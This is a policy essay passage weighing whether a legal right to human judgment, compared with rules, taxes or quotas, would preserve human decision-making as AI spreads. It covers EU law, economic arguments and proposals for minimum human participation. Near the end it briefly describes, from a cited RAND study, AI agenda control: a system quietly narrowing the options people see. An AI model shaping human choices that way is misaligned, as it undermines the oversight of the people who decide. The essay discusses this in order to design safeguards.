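Even Quebec's 1977 law let young people choose an English-language college after secondary school. Only 2.9% of native French speakers did so in 1981, and 5.8% in 2010, as Ciamarra and Lamarre report. A comparable rule for medicine would protect practice during training and let qualified doctors decide when to rely on AI. It would be much easier to defend to the people it bound than a lifelong limit. But a radiologist who delegates every scan after she qualifies may get no practice at all, whereas someone who learned French at school can keep speaking it at home.

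## What a right adds to a rule, a tax or a standard

A country could give people a right to human judgment and place the duties on hospitals, firms and public bodies, so that the right doesn't bind the people who hold it. It would still have to decide whether they may waive the right, because a right that people can waive may do nothing to preserve the shared capacity for human judgment.

In the game with a hundred firms, for example, the law might give every firm a right to have a person decide its own cases. Each firm gains 9.7 by waiving the right, so all hundred waive it and each ends up at −20, as it would have without the right.

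The result changes if each firm has a right that the *other* firms do not delegate. A firm that wants to delegate must then persuade 99 others to waive that right, and each will want at least 0.3 in return, for a total of 29.7. Most firms would gain only 9.7 from delegating, so they don't. A firm that saved 50 could pay all the others and still come out 20 ahead. The economist Ronald Coase described this kind of bargaining, and why it often fails, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Negotiating with many people takes time and money, and a hospital could not bargain with thirty million patients. Any one patient could also hold out for most of the gain. In a large group, a right over other people's delegation will therefore work only if individual members cannot sell it.

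### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right over how one's own case is decided. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

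The consent exception works like the waiver in the game. If a bank offers an answer in a minute from its AI system or in two weeks from an employee, most applicants have good reason to take the quick answer. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but people don't need to be pressured to prefer a faster loan. Under the contract exception, the bank does not need to ask for consent.

Under both exceptions, applicants can still ask for a person to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision. But in practice these safeguards require very few human reviewers. If a bank makes a million automated decisions a year and one applicant in a thousand objects, it has 1,000 cases to review. At five a day, one employee can review them all in 200 working days.

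Article 22 also applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a radiologist who signs AI reports may take them outside its scope. But courts do look at how decisions are made in practice. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, describes a version that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that automation can be necessary for a contract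 even if a person could have made the decision.

Clarifying when automation counts as necessary could matter more than whether the article is worded as a prohibition. If automation is necessary only when no person could make the decision, a bank with competent loan officers cannot use the contract exception. Under a looser reading, the bank can use the exception and may then see little reason to keep its loan officers.

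None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies more on duties that the people affected cannot waive. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

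A patient cannot waive these duties in return for a faster scan, but the Act does not give her a personal claim to the oversight either. If a hospital neglects it, she can complain to the supervising authority, which decides what to do.

Article 86 does give individuals a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. But it covers only systems on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Software that reads scans generally counts as high-risk under a separate category, as a medical device, so Article 86 would not help a patient whose tumour the software missed.

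These provisions will also take effect later than planned. Lawmakers agreed a new timetable in May (Society for Computers and Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and adopted it on 29 June (Society for Computers and Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The high-risk duties, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a part of the Act that began to apply in August 2026, but people can probably make little use of it until the high-risk rules take effect.

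Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, comes closer to an unwaivable right to human judgment. It covers people such as delivery riders and requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It has no exception for workers who agree to let an algorithm decide. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, but only three had done so by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

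### Mill's nine-hour day and Schelling's helmets

The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) why people might want a law that restricts them. He supposed that if all factory workers cut their day from ten hours to nine, they would earn as much as before, or nearly as much. They might still fail to make the change without a law. A worker who insisted on nine hours while others worked ten would lose his job or a tenth of his pay. And if nearly everyone stopped after nine hours, anyone who continued could earn an extra hour's wages and still benefit from the others' restraint.

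A legal limit would assure each worker that the others would stop too. Mill thought such a law would give effect to the workers' own judgment of their interests instead of overruling it. He offered this as an illustration, without recommending that Parliament pass the law. The argument justifies the limit only to people who want the shorter day, so it would not justify a similar limit to firms that gain nothing from the shared capacity for judgment.

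In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed ice hockey players who went without helmets although they knew it was foolish. One player said that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Schelling showed that many such choices depend on how many other people make the same choice.

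In 1979, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory only for players who signed their first contract from that June on. Existing players could go without if they signed a waiver. About 70% of players already wore helmets in 1979, and the last player without one retired in 1997. The waiver did not undermine the rule because new players could not use it. A hospital regulator could similarly require only new radiologists to read some scans without AI, but the exempt radiologists might lose the skills they are supposed to teach.

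### Basu's argument from large numbers

In *Coercion, Contract and the Limits of the Market* (2007), the economist Kaushik Basu argues that the law may be justified in banning a class of contracts even when each one benefits both parties and harms nobody else, because a large number of them together can do harm. In an earlier article, *The Economics and Law of Sexual Harassment in the Workplace* (2003), he imagines employers who offer higher wages to workers who give up their protection from harassment. One such contract would have no noticeable effect on anyone else. But if many workers signed one, wages could fall in the jobs that still offered protection, and people who could not bear harassment would be worse off.

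The same thing could happen with scans. Suppose a clinic spends €1 million a year to keep radiologists available and another €20 on each scan they read. If all 100,000 patients choose a human reading, each reading costs €30. If one patient chooses an AI reading instead, the price for the others rises by about a hundredth of a cent. If 90,000 do, it rises to €120. A patient who would have paid €50 for a human reading then goes without, although no single choice raised the price noticeably.

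One objection is that this happens in every market. People who stop buying printed newspapers make them more expensive for the remaining readers, yet few would ban reading the news online. Basu therefore limits the argument to preferences that nobody should be penalized for having. Most people would include the wish to avoid harassment. The wish for a human radiologist is a much less clear case, especially if the AI system is more accurate. The wish to be able to challenge a decision about one's own body seems a better candidate.

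The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Tony & Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985). Workers in a religious foundation's businesses testified that they did not want wages, but the Court applied the minimum-wage law to them anyway. It reasoned that if people could decline the law's protection, employers might pressure others to do so, and wages at competing businesses would fall. The workers could not waive their right, partly because a waiver could harm other workers.

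### The 48-hour week and its opt-out

The EU's Working Time Directive, which dates from 1993 and was recast in 2003, allows a test of these arguments. It limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime, normally measured over four months. A member state may let individual workers opt out of the limit, but employers may not punish those who refuse. Britain negotiated this exception and made general use of it from 1998, when it put the directive into national law.

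According to the European Commission's 2004 review of the directive, about 16% of the British workforce said they worked more than 48 hours a week, compared with about 15% in the early 1990s. The Confederation of British Industry, an employers' organisation, estimated at the time that about a third of workers had signed an opt-out. The limit had evidently done little to reduce long hours by then. Long hours later became less common, although the opt-out remained, and it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

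These figures only partly support Mill. About twice as many people had signed as worked the long hours, so many employers were probably collecting signatures as a precaution. Unlike the hundred firms, which all waive their right, most workers had not signed. Perhaps their jobs never required more than 48 hours, or they did not want the extra pay enough to work longer. A waivable right fails completely only if nearly everyone gains by waiving it.

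The Commission also doubted that workers had always chosen freely, because employers commonly presented the opt-out together with the employment contract. A new recruit can legally refuse to sign the opt-out, but she may not want to start a job that way. Patients would be in a similar position if a hospital included consent to AI readings in its admission forms.

The opt-out spread because the Court of Justice ruled in 2000 and 2003 that time doctors spend on call at a hospital counts as work. Many hospitals could not cover their nights with each doctor limited to 48 hours a week, so several governments introduced an opt-out mainly for health services and similar work. They could have recruited more doctors instead, but doctors take years to train.

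The effects of the limit itself are easier to measure in hospitals. Cappuccio and colleagues (2009) compared 19 junior doctors in Coventry on 48-hour or 56-hour rotas and found about a third fewer medical errors on the shorter one, though the study is too small to be conclusive. Some surgeons feared that shorter hours would leave juniors with too little practice. John Temple's *Time for Training* (2010), a review for the English health service, concluded that good training was possible in a 48-hour week, but not where juniors spent much of their time covering nights with poor supervision. Similarly, a rule that reserved scans for juniors would achieve little if nobody had time to discuss their mistakes.

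### What calling the limit a right could add

A limit can bind everyone without giving anyone a right, as hockey's helmet rule did and Article 14 of the AI Act does. Defenders of a right must therefore show what it adds to an ordinary rule with the same content.

A right might add a floor, meaning a limit on how far delegation can go. A tax lets anyone delegate who is willing to pay it, so the amount of delegation depends on how much firms save, which the regulator may misjudge. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that under this kind of uncertainty, limiting the quantity directly can be better if the harm rises steeply beyond some point. The assurance game has such a point, because mutual cover survives if 39 firms leave and collapses if a fortieth does. If the tax were slightly too low, 45 might leave, whereas issuing only 39 permits would preserve the arrangement.

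The limit on the number of permits creates the floor, but permits are an ordinary regulation, and a minister could issue ten more the following year to save money. A right would make the floor harder to lower.

A right can also let people go to court when the authorities do nothing. Günter Fuß, a firefighter in the German city of Halle, worked about 54 hours a week and asked the city to respect the 48-hour limit. The city moved him to an office job against his will. In 2010, the Court of Justice held that he could rely on the limit and claim compensation for the extra hours.

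Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber and Ola drivers have used their GDPR rights in court. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that people were meaningfully involved in some decisions to close drivers' accounts.

Each of these people had lost something specific. A patient would find it much harder to sue over her country's shortage of radiologists, since it may never harm her. *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a climate case before the European Court of Human Rights, suggests a way around this. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court held that the four members had not shown they were affected severely enough to bring a case, but it allowed the association to bring one and found a violation.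 A patients' association might likewise sue over a loss spread too thinly for any one patient to bring a case.

Winning a case may not be enough to change policy, however. Two months after the judgment, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing what the court required. Courts are also poorly placed to decide how many radiologists to train, and they may defer to the health ministry whose decision the patients are challenging.

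The other possible advantage of a right is that it is harder to repeal, but this depends mostly on where lawmakers put it. A constitution or treaty is difficult to change, whereas Article 22 is in an ordinary EU regulation, and the Commission has proposed to rewrite it, citing simplification. The word "right" may still have some influence. In its April note, the Council of the EU justifies the compromise partly by saying that it preserves the "rights-based nature" of the provision, and versions of this right have been in EU law since 1995.

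The difficulty of changing a right also protects its exceptions. In December 2008 the European Parliament voted to phase out the general opt-out from the 48-hour limit on the working week. National governments disagreed, negotiations collapsed in April 2009, and the opt-out survived. If lawmakers create a right to human judgment with a broad exception for people who consent, they may find the exception very hard to remove later.

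### What a fixed right could cost

Some of the same features make a right poorly suited to controlling a technology that changes every few months. A right to have a doctor read every scan might be sensible when AI systems miss many tumours, but it could harm patients once the systems find tumours better than doctors do. A regulator can revise a training quota every year, but amending a constitution may take decades, and courts can reinterpret a right only when someone brings a suitable case.

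Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by making the right more general. A right to competent independent checking would let a regulator decide each year how many radiologists that takes. But giving the regulator more discretion reduces what the right adds to an ordinary rule.

A fixed right also ignores differences among the people it binds. It would stop the firm that saves 50 by delegating, although the harm to the others is less than 30. Exceptions for rural clinics and similar cases would help, but each one gives other institutions a reason to claim that they qualify. In the Acemoglu model, AI accuracy has what the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative calls a "sweet spot". Delegation may also have a best level, though nobody has measured it. If it does, a right that forbids too much delegation wastes the benefits of AI, and one that forbids too little does not save the capacity.

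A right that binds firms in only one country can also leave them worse off if they have competitors abroad. Suppose 60 of the hundred firms are in a country that forbids delegation, and the other 40 are elsewhere and all delegate. If all hundred draw on the same international supply of human judgment, each of the 60 ends up at −12, which is still better than the −20 it would have if everyone delegated. But the 40 have lower costs and may take some of the 60's customers. A bound firm that loses more than 8 this way would have been better off without the right.

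This threat is small for hospitals, since few patients go abroad for a routine scan, but much greater for software companies and law firms. The GDPR and the AI Act can apply to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. A right attached to the customer can therefore bind a foreign supplier, but it would not make that supplier train anyone in the customer's country.

Even within Europe, some workers have less protection than others. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* points out that the Platform Work Directive covers only platform work and that an employer can comply with data protection law while imposing unreasonable targets. It proposes that all workers have a common floor of protection, including independent human review, and that unions negotiate how employers introduce and design AI systems. This combination improves on a detailed right because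 negotiators can adapt the terms to each workplace, while a weak union cannot agree to less than the floor.

### The proposed Right to AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a Right to AI, which would give people a say in how AI is used and let them decide how much to delegate to it. They draw on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in the 1960s that residents should have a collective right to shape their city. They treat AI as infrastructure that a community should govern in a similar way.

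The case for collective rights rests on four claims. People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Minorities need a voice because AI systems trained on large datasets may ignore their values. Communities should be able to form their own views of what is true or valuable, without a few companies controlling the information they see. The public produces much of the data AI depends on, so it should share control over how companies use that data.

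The argument about forming independent views is closest to the concern about retained judgment. If citizens regularly question what AI systems are for, they practise the kind of judgment Yao wants to preserve, even if nobody reads scans by eye anymore. A right to participate also adapts more easily than a fixed limit, because participants can change their minds as AI improves.

Mushkani and colleagues describe four levels of public control. People may merely consume AI services, give feedback that companies can ignore, rely on government regulation, or govern AI themselves through bodies such as citizens' assemblies and data trusts, which manage data on a community's behalf. Experts still have a role at the top level. In healthcare, for instance, a community might set the aims while specialists decide the technical details.

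A right to take part in changing the rules has been called a "power right", and in Hohfeld's terms it is closer to a power than to a claim, because it does not guarantee any particular result. A citizens' assembly might decide to close the last radiology training programme because its members preferred cheaper scans. Defenders of participation could accept this as a legitimate choice. The interest theory of rights allows for the view that the human ability to read scans should be preserved whether or not people want to keep it, but anyone who holds that view would need a further limit on what the assembly may decide.

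The nine examples of participation offered in support of the proposal had mixed results. In one, donors, volunteers and charities helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. When researchers tested it on past data, it sent more donations to poorer areas than the earlier human decisions had, and participants said they trusted it more. But Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that many of the projects shared knowledge more than power, and that companies may invite participation for publicity. The food project is evidence that participation can work, but it did not depend on a legal right to take part, so it doesn't show that people need one.

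*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) develops the idea for city governments. Its proposed entitlements include notice that an AI system is in use, a real share in decisions about it, and ways to contest the results. In studies with Montreal residents, structured discussion reduced disagreement about some qualities of a street but left other disagreements in place. An assembly on AI would presumably also have to make rules that some of its members opposed.

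Mushkani and colleagues present the Right to AI as a complement to markets and state regulation. Citizens may lack the expertise or time to take part in its assemblies, or may favour local interests, and the assemblies need funding. Wealthier communities would find these problems easier to manage. A national training quota, by contrast, would protect a town even if its residents never attended a meeting.

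### Minimum human participation

A right to human judgment might require a minimum number of people in important decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes such minimums for areas like democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The study, done for the American research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

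The central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. A minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many people and AI systems they contain. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it is not enough to track the size of the coalitions without also tracking who is in them.

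A hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority vote shows how the threshold might work. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table counts them by membership.

| AI seats | Only people | People and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, every majority includes at least one person, and the three people can outvote the AI systems. With three AI seats, the AI systems can decide alone, and the people can't decide anything without an AI vote. A court could enforce a limit of two by counting seats, without judging how carefully anyone had thought.

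However, the rule protects less than it seems to. Suppose the two AI seats always vote together because they run on the same model, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI seats lose only if all three people oppose them, so they are on the winning side seven times out of eight, while each person is on the winning side only five times out of eight.

A stricter rule might require four votes, so that every decision needs votes from at least two people. But then the three people could not act without an AI vote, even to remove the AI systems from the committee. In general, if *a* of the five seats belong to AI and a decision requires *q* votes, no decision can pass without a person's vote when *q* is greater than *a*, and people can decide alone when *q* is no greater than 5 − *a*. With two AI seats, both conditions hold only when *q* is 3. A right meant to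 keep decisions reversible should require both.

EU law already has a threshold of this kind. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

Seat counts don't help when an AI system influences the decision before the vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control, in which the system does not vote but shapes the options people see. If it reduces fifty possible screening policies to three, five people can vote freely and never learn about the other 47. They may also just accept its recommendation. Boudreaux therefore suggests tracking how often people override AI systems and how much time they have to decide, though a low override rate is hard to interpret, as with the Spanish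 police.

A seat on a committee also wouldn't maintain anyone's ability to read scans. Moon and Boudreaux separately recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. Keeping these would come closer to protecting the shared capacity for judgment, but it would be more expensive and much harder for a court to check.

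### How to tell whether a right works better

A fair comparison would need two similar regions with the same limit on delegation. Only a regulator could enforce the limit in one region, while in the other people and associations could also sue, and the legislature could lower the limit only by a special majority. Researchers would then compare how well hospitals managed without AI, for example by testing their staff on archived scans, and how much the limit added to spending, delays and missed tumours.

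A study would need to follow the regions through a budget crisis or a change of government, because a right and a rule may work equally well while everyone supports them. If the region with only a regulator cut its training places and the region with the right did not, this would be good evidence for the right. The evidence would be weaker if the region with the right kept its places but its new radiologists could not spot an AI system's mistakes.

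Existing laws allow weaker tests. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether associations may bring certain cases without instructions from an affected individual. Researchers could compare similar countries that made different choices to see whether companies give their human reviewers more time and authority where associations can bring these cases. The late introduction of the Platform Work Directive would also help them estimate whether requiring a human decision reduces the number of wrongly closed accounts. But that would test the effect of the unwaivable duty, not whether workers benefit from holding it as a right.

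The case for a right would be weaker if most lawsuits came from professions protecting their incomes, or if organisations responded by hiring people to approve AI decisions without reading them. A regulator with enough inspectors might achieve the same results more cheaply. Social Europe cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers about new technology improved their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. If firms will consult workers voluntarily, or because a regulator asks them to, a right to be consulted adds little. It would matter most in firms that refuse, and such firms are unlikely to volunteer for an experiment like this one.
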